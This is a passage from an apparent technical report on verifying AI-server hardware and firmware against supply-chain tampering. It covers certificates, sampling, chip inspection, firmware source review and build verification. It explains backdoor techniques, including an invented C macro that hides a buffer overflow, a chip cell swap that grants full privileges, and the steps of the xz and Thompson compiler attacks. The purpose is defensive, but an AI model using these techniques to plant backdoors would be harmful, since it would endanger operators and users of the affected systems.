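Dell's version for servers also uses a key that the BMC protects. The program challenges the BMC to prove that it holds this key, and stops before comparing any parts if the proof or the signature fails. The program needs no network connection, which suits a data centre that keeps new machines isolated.

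This check is good at finding a swapped drive or a missing memory module. It is weaker against a careful forger, because most parts simply report a serial number, and a counterfeit can report a copied one. An added chip that taps the wires between other parts reports nothing, so it doesn't appear in the inventory. The check also doesn't reveal a malicious part that was already in the machine when the manufacturer made the list.

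Some parts can prove their identity. The Seagate drives that Diamond and colleagues used hold private keys, with certificates that lead back to Seagate. Each drive signs its reply to a challenge and, in a second exchange, signs the hashes of its firmware together with a nonce. A counterfeiter who copied only the serial number could not produce these signatures.

Legitimate changes also cause mismatches. If a reseller adds memory, the inventory no longer matches the factory's list, so NSA wants contracts to require a delta platform certificate, a signed record of what changed. After a repair, the machine's owner can usually issue one itself. Diamond and colleagues also describe methods that involve the supplier. Intel's system generates new certificates after the owner uploads the new configuration, while a Dell technician records the new parts and Dell signs the revised list. A sovereign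 data centre would probably prefer to sign its own records, since it can then approve a repair without sending an inventory of the machine abroad.

### The NIST trial

NIST Special Publication 1800-34, a guide by Diamond and colleagues, reports a trial of these checks on real machines. The project began with laptops from Dell, HP Inc. and Lenovo, then added three servers: a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a machine built on an Intel S2600WTT board. The team attached three Seagate drives to the Intel server.

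Each server maker supplied its own program for checking platform certificates. For the Dell and HP laptops, the team used HIRS, an open-source program from the NSA that its developers describe as a prototype for testing. Eclypsium's scanner examined the firmware of all the machines, and commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and Archer collected the results and raised alerts.

The genuine machines passed the checks. The team also ran tests that were supposed to fail. It gave Intel's program the parts list of a different computer, then the wrong platform certificate, and the program rejected both. It changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine to imitate a swapped component, and the monitoring system detected the difference. When the team removed the cover of an HP laptop, the laptop locked itself until an administrator released it.

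These tests show that the programs detect a plain mismatch, which most errors and crude substitutions would produce. They provide little evidence of how the programs would perform against a determined attacker, because the trial was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat the defences. For example, nobody built a counterfeit that reported the right serial number.

The project also excluded changes to the operating system and any protection that a customer cannot verify electronically, such as seals, photographs of boards or X-rays. It lacked signed reference values for firmware, which the guide leaves to future work. Eclypsium's scanner could flag an unexpected or outdated firmware version, but it detected later changes by comparing the machine's firmware with its first scan, so any tampering before that scan would have become part of the baseline.

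None of the machines was an AI server like the DGX B200. A buyer of such servers would have to add checks for the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips and the network cards, and ask whether the manufacturer's certificate lists those components.

### How many servers to inspect

A program can check the platform certificate of every server. Reading flash chips and X-raying boards takes skilled people much longer, so an operator with 1,000 servers will probably do this for only a sample. NSA suggests using random samples even for the certificate check until the operator has automated it.

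Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 servers are altered and an auditor picks 50 at random. The chance that the first is unaltered is 990/1,000, the chance that the next is too is 989/999, and so on for 50 servers:

P(no altered server) = 990/1,000 × 989/999 × … × 941/951 ≈ 0.60

The sample therefore includes at least one altered server about 40% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 260 inspections. If only one server is altered, a sample of 50 includes it 5% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 950 inspections.

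The auditor also has to recognise the change. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the auditor's method can reveal this type of change.

| Altered servers among 1,000 | Servers inspected | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that the auditor finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 260 | 95% | 48% |
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% | 48% |

Multiplying the two chances is correct if the method detects the change on all the altered servers or on none. For example, an auditor whose X-ray images are too coarse to show an added chip will miss it on every board. If the method has a 50% chance of working, the chance of success cannot exceed 50% without a better method, even if the auditor inspects all 1,000 servers. If the auditor instead carelessly overlooks half of the altered servers at random, each additional one in the sample gives another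 chance of detection, and inspecting 260 servers finds at least one of the 10 about 75% of the time.

The arithmetic also requires a random sample. The buyer should draw the serial numbers after delivery, because a supplier or shipper who knew them in advance could avoid tampering with those machines. A sophisticated attacker may need to compromise only one server, such as the one that distributes firmware updates to the rest. Random sampling is a poor defence against that, so the operator should inspect its most sensitive machines every time.

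### The dispute over chips on Supermicro boards

The best-known allegation of added chips is Bloomberg's October 2018 report that Chinese agents had planted chips on server boards made by Supermicro, a California company. EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018) recounts the central claim that in 2015 Amazon had found a microchip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that was not in the boards' design. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources in companies and the US government.

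The companies denied the story in unusually specific terms. Amazon denied that it had known of malicious chips or modified hardware when it acquired the company Elemental, or that it had worked with the FBI on the matter, according to AIwire (2018). Apple's chief executive called the story a complete lie. In a later statement, Supermicro listed rebuttals from the heads of the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI and from the director of national intelligence.

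Supermicro then commissioned an outside audit. In a December 2018 letter quoted in Dark Reading's *Supermicro*, the company told customers that an investigations firm had tested a "representative sample" of boards. The sample included the type of board in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by the companies in the article, and newer boards. The firm examined the boards, ran functional tests and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro released neither the report nor the firm's name, though Reuters identified the firm as Nardello & Co., according to Fortune (2018).

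In February 2021 Bloomberg published a sequel with broader claims. According to Data Center Dynamics, it alleged that the US Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010, and that Intel had a similar incident in 2014. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes a passage in which fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials told Bloomberg that the authorities had been examining China's use of Supermicro products for years. The FBI had begun a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and monitored the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. An adviser to two security firms said the FBI had asked the firms as recently as 2018 to analyse Supermicro equipment with added chips, according to the article's text as reproduced in Proteus Cyber's *The Long Hack*.

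Supermicro replied that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer or government agency had told it about one. That could be true even if the FBI had investigated in secret, because the bureau would have had no reason to inform a company whose staff it was monitoring. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, still described the original report as widely disputed.

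The implants remain unproved on the public evidence, mainly because neither article came with a board that independent specialists could examine. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) had doubted the claim partly because he expected a photograph of the chip to have emerged if attackers had planted it widely. He also argued that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. The later discoveries about Supermicro's BMC updates support that second point, because an attacker who can bypass a signature check can install malicious firmware without adding a part that an X-ray could reveal.

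The audit makes a widespread implant on those types of board less likely, but it can't rule out a few altered boards for chosen customers. Suppose the firm had examined 50 boards at random and could recognise any implant. If 6% of all boards were altered, a sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in 20. The firm would almost certainly miss an implant in a few dozen boards out of many thousands. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how the firm chose the boards or whether it compared them with the design files.

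A buyer can best check for added chips by comparing the board with the supplier's layout, which shows which parts belong on it. Without the layout, the buyer can compare several boards with one another and investigate any part that appears on only some of them, although manufacturers also change components between batches for ordinary reasons. Reading the flash chips may not reveal an implant, because one that changes data on its way from the flash chip to the BMC leaves genuine firmware in the chip, and the hash still matches.

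Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* says that signed certificates let customers confirm that a delivered server matches the one the company built. This check addresses tampering after manufacture, but Bloomberg's 2018 story alleged tampering in the supply chain that produced the boards.

### Altered circuits inside a chip

Altered silicon (case 6) leaves nothing unusual on the board, so an inspector has to open the chip and compare its circuits with the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with nominal feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres.

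A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation, with filler cells in the gaps. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team changed the design files instead, which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and file. The team made ten changes for each chip. In six, the file showed a different cell from the one on the chip, and in the other four, it showed only filler where the chip had a working cell. A second team then searched for the changes without knowing where they were.

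1. The second team milled away the packaging and etched off the silicon from the back, until the lowest layer of cells was visible.
2. It took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope and stitched them together.
3. Software aligned the combined picture with the design file and cut out an image of every cell.
4. It compared each image with a reference image of the cell that the file specified, and looked for working cells where there should have been filler.
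5. People examined the cells that the software had flagged.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, a detection rate of 92.5%.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The 517 false alarms are few enough to check by eye. Dust caused many of them, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. All three missed changes were replaced cells on that chip. The researchers hoped to find such changes in future with cleaner rooms, better microscopes and improved software.

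A newer study, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), only partly supports that hope. The researchers reanalysed the same pictures by comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier one had missed. On the 28-nanometre chip, false alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91, but on the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright marks as vias.

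The study also found cells that do different jobs but look the same. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In four of them, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. Because the vias are in identical places, sharper pictures of the same kind would not tell them apart.

Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, to show what an attacker could do with these pairs. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. The researchers simulated the design but did not manufacture it. Such a crude backdoor would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden. A version that waited for a trigger would need more changes.

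The chip's designer can remedy this by leaving out the nine look-alike cell types, which increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. A buyer can't make this change but can ask whether the designer has.

Buyers of AI servers cannot repeat the comparison, mainly because they lack the design files. A chip designer sends the layout to the factory but otherwise keeps it as a trade secret. A buyer could photograph two GPUs and compare them, but a factory prints the same pattern on every chip in a production run, so an alteration in that pattern would appear in both.

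The size of a GPU is another obstacle. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph NVIDIA's H100, which covers about 800 square millimetres and has much smaller features that would require more detailed images. The procedure also destroys the chip. X-ray methods can reach a high resolution and leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that these methods so far require a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

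A large state customer might persuade a chip designer to let an agreed laboratory compare the chip with the original layout file. The result would still depend on the designer's honesty, because both studies assume that the original layout contains no backdoor. If someone had added one before the file went to the factory, the chip would match the file and the comparison would miss the backdoor.

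## How firmware source code is reviewed

Attestation and inspection cannot expose a backdoor in the supplier's design or official release, so somebody has to study the supplier's code to find it. A skilled team can do this with compiled firmware, as NVIDIA's researchers did with AMI's BMC code, but source code is much easier to follow because it keeps the programmers' comments and their variable and function names. Most buyers first have to persuade a supplier to let them see the source code.

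### Ways to see the source

A buyer can avoid the problem by choosing open-source firmware where it exists. OpenBMC, a Linux Foundation project, publishes firmware for BMCs, and coreboot is an open alternative to conventional UEFI firmware. Anyone can download the code, search it with any tool and publish the results. But public code may still go unreviewed, and server makers usually change it for their own boards. A buyer needs the source for those changes too, or it will review slightly different firmware from what it bought.

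A large customer can negotiate a contract for access to the source code of closed firmware, either with the server maker or with the company that wrote the base firmware, such as AMI. A useful contract covers the build scripts and version history as well as the code, and gives the buyer each new release in time to review it before installation. A customer ordering a few dozen servers probably won't get such terms.

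Some suppliers instead offer a reading room on premises they control or have approved. Reviewers read the code there on the supplier's computers and cannot take copies away. This limits leaks, but the supplier may also bar reviewers from installing their own analysis tools or compiling the code.

The supplier can also show the code to an outside security firm and give customers the firm's report. The buyer then sees no source code and has to trust the firm. Cloud companies used to arrange many of these audits separately, which Microsoft saw as a drawback because the assurance typically reached only the cloud company involved.

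Some firmware usually stays closed whichever route the buyer takes. Much of the code that sets up Intel's recent processors and their memory comes from Intel as a compiled binary, which coreboot has to include. Processor microcode and NVIDIA's GPU firmware are also closed. A government could read all of a server's OpenBMC and coreboot code without seeing the first code that its processor runs or the firmware of its eight GPUs.

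The makers of closed code do commission audits of it. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists flaws, several of high severity, that internal and outside auditors found in AMD's server platforms. The affected components include the IOMMU, which operators rely on to limit devices' access to memory, and SEV-SNP, which they rely on to protect virtual machines. Customers benefit from the fixes but don't choose what the auditors examine.

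### A review from threat model to retest

The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out what a firmware review should cover, and *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the procedure from the perspective of a reviewing firm, NCC Group. If a government had obtained the source code of a BMC's firmware, a thorough review might go as follows.

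1. The reviewers agree on the scope and a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they could reach and what they would want. For a BMC, the attackers might include someone on the management network and someone with administrator rights on the main server. The supplier provides design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers.
2. They make an inventory of third-party code and look up each version in public lists of vulnerabilities. This is quick when the supplier has kept good records. It is slow when programmers have copied parts of a library into their own files.
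3. They run automated tools over all the code to find suspicious patterns, such as a copy without a length check. Developers can tell these tools to ignore a line, so the reviewers also look at the warnings that the developers have silenced.
4. People read the code where a flaw would do most harm. In the update code, they trace every route by which new firmware can reach the flash chip and ask which bytes the signature covers. That question would have led them to the table that attackers could rewrite in Supermicro's updates. In the login code, they look for fixed passwords and for requests that need no login. They also look for debugging commands that should not be in a finished product, such as AMI's undocumented memory interface.
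5. They fuzz the firmware, which means that a program feeds it millions of malformed inputs and records any crash. With the source, they can compile a version that reports memory errors which would otherwise pass unnoticed.
6. They write a report that gives each flaw a severity score and explains how to reproduce it. The report should also state how many days the work took and which parts nobody examined.
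7. The supplier repairs the flaws, and the reviewers test the repairs. They need to look at the surrounding code as well, since a repair can introduce a new flaw.

Fuzzing is better at finding crashes than backdoors. Suppose the login code accepts any password if the request contains a secret 8-byte value. A fuzzer trying a million values per second would need more than half a million years to try all 2<sup>64</sup> of them. Some fuzzers can work out the value by tracking the comparisons the program makes, but an attacker can prevent that by storing only a hash of the value. In either case, a person reading the login code would probably notice the odd comparison.

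A buyer can estimate how many flaws reviewers missed by hiring two teams that work separately. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B has found half of the flaws that team A found. If it has also found half of all the flaws, the total is 15 / 0.5 = 30. The two lists together contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain undiscovered.

The estimated number of flaws is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The estimate gives no protection against a backdoor that its author worked to hide.

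### A backdoor that looks like a mistake

The following invented fragment, in the programming language C, handles a login request.

```
#define SAFE_COPY(dest, dest_size, src, n)  memcpy(dest, src, n)

char username[32];
SAFE_COPY(username, sizeof(username), request, request_length);
```

The last line copies the username from the request into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits. The line looks safe because it passes the size of that space to SAFE_COPY, which should refuse a longer name, but the first line makes the compiler replace SAFE_COPY with memcpy, an ordinary copying command, and drop the size. A 200-byte username therefore overwrites 168 bytes of other data. This is a buffer overflow, the type of flaw that let NVIDIA's researchers run their own code on a BMC without logging in.

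In real firmware the two halves could be in different files, thousands of lines apart. A reviewer who read only the login code would find nothing wrong with it.

That first line could have been written by someone planting a backdoor, or by a programmer rushing to meet a deadline with a compiler that did not support the safe command. The version history may show who added the line and what reason they gave, and reviewers can check that person's other changes. But a competent attacker would have prepared an innocent reason, so reviewers may never learn whether the author intended a backdoor, although they can still get the line removed.

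### The UK centre that examined Huawei's code

The longest public test of source-code review took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's telecom equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed high-level British security clearance. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the final decision on which products they examined. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the work each year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

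The centre was small for its task. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018, a year in which it completed 39 product evaluations, and 39 staff at the end of 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the analysts could not have examined Huawei's equipment effectively without tools that scanned all of it. Huawei also multiplied the work by maintaining many versions of each product. In 2019, for example, the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators.

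The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives the most detailed public account of what the reviewers found. They compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. Among other things, they examined how the software used OpenSSL, an open-source library for encrypted connections. OpenSSL often handles data from untrusted sources, so a supplier needs to update it promptly, which is much easier with one copy than with dozens.

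| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Smaller fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

The later version was far tidier, yet it still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

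The reviewers also counted copying functions in the compiled code for a circuit board that handles data from untrusted sources. About 11% of direct calls to copy blocks of memory used an unsafe function, as did about 22% of direct calls to copy text. Huawei's own coding rules had required safe functions since 2013.

The reviewers found definitions in the source, like the SAFE_COPY line, that turned a safe command into an unsafe one. Other definitions kept the safe command but gave it the length of the incoming data as the size of the destination, so its size check compared that length with itself and allowed every copy. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

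The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects. That judgement covers only the flaws the centre found, so it can't rule out a backdoor that the centre missed. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 alone. With so many flaws, an attacker would hardly have needed a backdoor, and a deliberate flaw would have been hard to distinguish from the others.

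### What the oversight board could assure

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the centre learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* concluded that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. By the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could offer "only limited assurance", and it said the same in the next two reports. This was partly because the centre had trouble confirming that the source code it reviewed was the code used to build the firmware in British networks.

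The board found the reviewers highly skilled, and annual audits by the accountants Ernst & Young supported their independence from Huawei's headquarters. The board also judged that Britain understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well, which would let the NCSC direct repairs in an emergency. But it could not promise that Huawei's next product would be better, because the company's development methods varied between teams.

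In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei corrected them but introduced another major flaw, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code in full. Huawei rewrote some of it in 2020, and the centre examined that code again. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, as expected, but that the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the products.

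By then, American sanctions had led Huawei to begin replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more hardware analysis for the redesigned products. The United States tightened the sanctions in May 2020. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them. The British government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The sanctions also covered the centre because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running.

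Ten years of review led to many fixes and an unusually frank public record of the code's quality, but did not make the supplier's engineering reliable. The reviewers' knowledge also became less useful when the supplier changed its parts. A state that set up a similar centre for AI servers would have to review firmware from several suppliers at once, including NVIDIA, which releases new firmware roughly every month.

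### India's source-code rules

India applies source-code requirements to whole classes of equipment. Its National Centre for Communication Security (NCCS) writes security requirements for telecom products, and approved laboratories test the products against them. NCCS's *L2 and (or) L3 LAN Switch* (2025) is a draft of such requirements for network switches, which data centres also use.

Under the draft, the manufacturer must let a laboratory review the source code, either at the laboratory or at an agreed place, which could be the manufacturer's own reading room. The manufacturer must also submit its software test document and sign an undertaking that the product is free from the weaknesses on several public lists, such as the list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

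The draft handles backdoors mainly through another undertaking, in which the manufacturer states that the switch contains no known malware or backdoors. The manufacturer supports this with a report of its own malware tests. Because the statement covers only known backdoors, an honest manufacturer could sign it while an intruder's undiscovered backdoor was in the code. The laboratory's review offers better protection if its staff have enough time and skill.

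India also has source-code rules for CCTV cameras, and suppliers have objected to them. Suppliers often object to such rules because of commercial secrecy. The Open Compute Project, for example, designed its review programme partly to reduce "competitive objections" to sharing source code.

Suppliers also have a security reason for caution, since a government laboratory that finds a flaw could keep it secret for the state's own use. In 2019 Britain's Huawei centre found a vulnerability of national significance, and Britain delayed giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected their networks. That delay was defensive, but a supplier cannot check what every government does with such information, and the risk grows with each government that demands the source.

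### The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme

Under the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), a supplier can show its code to one outside firm and use the result with many customers. The Open Compute Project launched the programme in 2023 with Microsoft and Google. The first approved reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, and firms such as ivision now also offer these reviews.

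A committee approves the reviewing firms, mainly by judging from sample reports how well they find flaws and justify a conclusion that a flaw is absent. New firms serve a one-year probation. A company may not control the firm that audits it, and firms with ties to sellers of vulnerabilities or exploits may not take part.

Reviews come in three scopes. Scope 1 covers the firmware's source code and design. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, such as those around the protected areas that run confidential virtual machines. Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, reviewers in scopes 2 and 3 also read the code that describes a chip's circuits. That could expose a backdoor in the chip's design.

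The supplier receives a detailed private report, while the scope document and a signed short report are made public. The short report identifies the firmware version by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. The Open Compute Project keeps the short reports in a public repository, sorted by supplier, year and product, so a buyer can look for the exact firmware it intends to install.

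The short report from a S.A.F.E. review shows that a qualified firm examined the firmware and describes what the firm found. As Kondziela and colleagues explain, the review has no pass or fail result. The supplier chooses the reviewer and decides whether to publish, so an embarrassing review may never appear. However, the reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the supplier has withheld too much information, and a buyer can make publication a condition of purchase.

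In January 2026, the programme gained a list of technical requirements that the Open Compute Project calls S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* gives examples: firmware needs quantum-resistant signatures, protection against rollback to older versions, and measurements that a verifier can request through SPDM. Reviewers now check products against the list. If a product doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewer explains whether it is still secure.

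The programme already covers firmware of the kind used in AI servers. AMI completed reviews of the Community Editions of its UEFI and BMC firmware in 2024. AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) announced another for a newer BMC product. Server makers typically adapt AMI's code, which changes the hash and adds code the reviewers have not seen, so these results don't automatically extend to the servers that use it. A buyer should ask for a report on the server maker's own version.

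Suppliers that want Microsoft to sign their UEFI code have a strong reason to take part, because since 20 October 2025 they have needed a S.A.F.E. review of at least scope 1 every 12 months. They need a new one sooner after a substantial change or the discovery of a vulnerability. Some boot loaders that already go through a separate review are exempt. These conditions appear in *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements*, a post by Microsoft employee kevintremblay (2021) that the company has since revised.

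The rule is hard for suppliers to ignore, because a server that enforces secure boot with only Microsoft's keys won't start a network card's driver unless Microsoft has signed it. But the rule covers only code that suppliers submit to Microsoft, such as boot loaders and drivers for add-in cards. It doesn't cover the main UEFI firmware or the BMC firmware, which server makers sign themselves.

### The cost of reviewing every release

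A review covers only one version of the firmware, and a later update can add a backdoor. When reviewing an update, reviewers can save work by examining only what has changed and how the changes affect the rest of the code. IOActive, which sells these reviews, expects this to cut the effort of reading code by 75–90% compared with a full review.

Suppose the full review of a BMC's firmware takes 100 working days and the supplier publishes 12 releases a year. Reviewing each release from scratch would take 1,200 days. By IOActive's estimate, the first review would take 100 days and each of the other 11 would take 10 to 25, for a total of 210 to 375 days. The follow-up reviews together would still take longer than the first. A supplier can spread the cost of reviews over all its customers, while a state that insists on its own review has to pay for all of it.

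Time may limit source-code review more than money does. *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), from India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, suggest that suppliers fix a high-severity flaw in ordinary computer systems within seven days if attackers could probably exploit it with AI. For a critical flaw, they call for an emergency release. An operator who waits three weeks for a review of the repair leaves the servers vulnerable for that time. The operator might instead install urgent repairs after a quick look at the changes and complete the full review afterwards.

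AI may also help defenders. CERT-In advises suppliers to use AI-assisted testing alongside conventional source-code analysis. AI-assisted review becomes mandatory under S.A.F.E. on 1 January 2027, according to IOActive. IOActive's experts check the AI's findings before they go into the final document.

That checking can take up much of the time an AI tool saves. For example, firmware might have 20,000 functions, the small units into which programmers divide code, and 10 of them might contain a serious flaw. A tool that flags 80% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones would produce 8 correct alerts and about 400 false ones. If an expert needs half an hour to check each alert, the checking would take about 204 hours, or about five working weeks.

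| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws found | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 8 | 400 | 204 |
| 100% | 2% | 10 | 400 | 205 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 8 | 40 | 24 |

In this example, improving the detection rate uncovers two more flaws but saves no time. Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces the checking to three days, which would make it practical to examine every monthly release. A tool that can demonstrate a flaw, for instance by producing an input that crashes the firmware, also saves the expert much of the half hour. This helps less with backdoors, because a hidden password works without crashing anything, and the expert still has to decide whether the feature has a legitimate purpose.

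A buyer with access to the source can measure how well a tool works on the firmware in question. The buyer's staff plant, say, 20 flaws and backdoors in a copy of the code and don't tell the tool's operators where they are. If the tool finds 15, its detection rate in the test is 75%, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The test's value depends on how realistic the planted backdoors are, so the staff should include some that resemble honest mistakes, like the SAFE_COPY line.

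## Matching the reviewed source to the firmware on the server

A careful review protects a server only if the supplier built the server's firmware from the code that the reviewers read. The server runs a binary that the supplier compiled from some version of the source, usually on machines the reviewers have never seen. An attacker can leave the reviewed source untouched and change the firmware later.

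### From source code to flash chip

| Stage | What could go wrong | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The supplier gives reviewers an old or incomplete copy | Compiling that copy and comparing the result with the release |
| Compiler | A malicious compiler adds a backdoor to clean source | Checking the compiler with a second, unrelated one |
| Build machine | Malware swaps a source file just before compilation | Compiling the same source on another machine |
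| Finished binary | An insider edits the file before the supplier signs it | Comparing the signed file with an independent build |
| Signature | A thief signs malicious firmware with the supplier's key | Looking up the file's hash in a public list of releases |
| Update | An attacker sends an old release with known flaws, or a special release to one customer | Checking the version number and the public list |
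| Flash chip | An intruder writes other firmware to the chip or blocks the update | Reading the chip, or checking a TPM quote |

In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders put a program on a build machine at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. When the compiler started, the program replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and distributed it to thousands of customers. Reviewing the stored source would not have revealed the change, and the signature was valid.

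### The xz backdoor

Reviewers can also read the wrong source. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz, a compression package that most versions of Linux include. Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. The attack worked as follows:

1. Jia Tan added malicious code to the project's public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing.
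2. The official release packages, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, also contained an altered build script that was not in the repository.
3. When a Linux distributor compiled the package under certain conditions, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the xz library.
4. On some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loaded this library. The hidden code then let the holder of a particular private key run commands on the machine.

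Someone who read only the repository could have seen the strange test files but not the script that activated them. Compiling the repository would have produced a clean library, and comparing it with the distributed one would have revealed a difference.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, instead found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and tracing the delay to xz. By then the malicious versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

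The case matters for firmware because many BMCs run Linux and include packages from outside projects. Reviewers need the exact files that go into the build, including scripts and test data. Independent compilation would not have exposed the backdoor if everyone had started from the release package, because every build would have contained it.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A compiler can add a backdoor even if all the source code, including the compiler's own, is clean. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) also cites an earlier discussion of compiler security in Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force.

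1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password when it compiles the login program. If someone uses the installed compiler to compile a new compiler from the clean source, it inserts both changes into the new one. Thompson concluded that people cannot establish trust in a program by examining source code alone.

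In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a way to detect this attack with a second compiler. In the check below, A is the suspect compiler, S is its reviewed source, T is an unrelated compiler, and A(S) is the program that A produces from S.

1. Compile S with A. If A came from S and compiles itself consistently, A(S) is identical to A.
2. Compile S with T to produce a new compiler, B = T(S). B's bytes differ from A's because T chooses different instructions, but B should do the same job.
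3. Compile S again, this time with B.
4. Compare B(S) with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are two versions of the same program and should produce identical output from the same source, so B(S) = A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, B(S) lacks the backdoor and does not match A.

Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor. T can be slow or primitive, but it must compile S correctly and not contain a backdoor that affects the check. The compiler must also produce the same output every time.

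The method shows only that a compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to review that source. A firmware buyer would then compile the firmware with the checked compiler. This is realistic for firmware that an open-source compiler can build, but harder when the supplier uses a closed-source compiler.

### Why two builds of the same firmware differ

A reproducible build gives the same binary, bit for bit, to anyone who compiles the same source. Independent parties can then detect a compromised build machine by comparing hashes of their binaries, because an attacker would have to compromise every party's machine in the same way to avoid a mismatch.

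Firmware often fails this test for harmless reasons:

- **Timestamps.** Many programs store the date and time of compilation, which differ for every build.
- **File paths.** Error messages can contain the name of the folder where the programmer kept the source.
- **Order.** A build script may process files in whatever order the disk returns them.
- **Tools.** Two versions of a compiler can choose different instructions for the same line of code.
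- **Signatures.** An independent builder doesn't have the supplier's private key and so cannot produce its signature.
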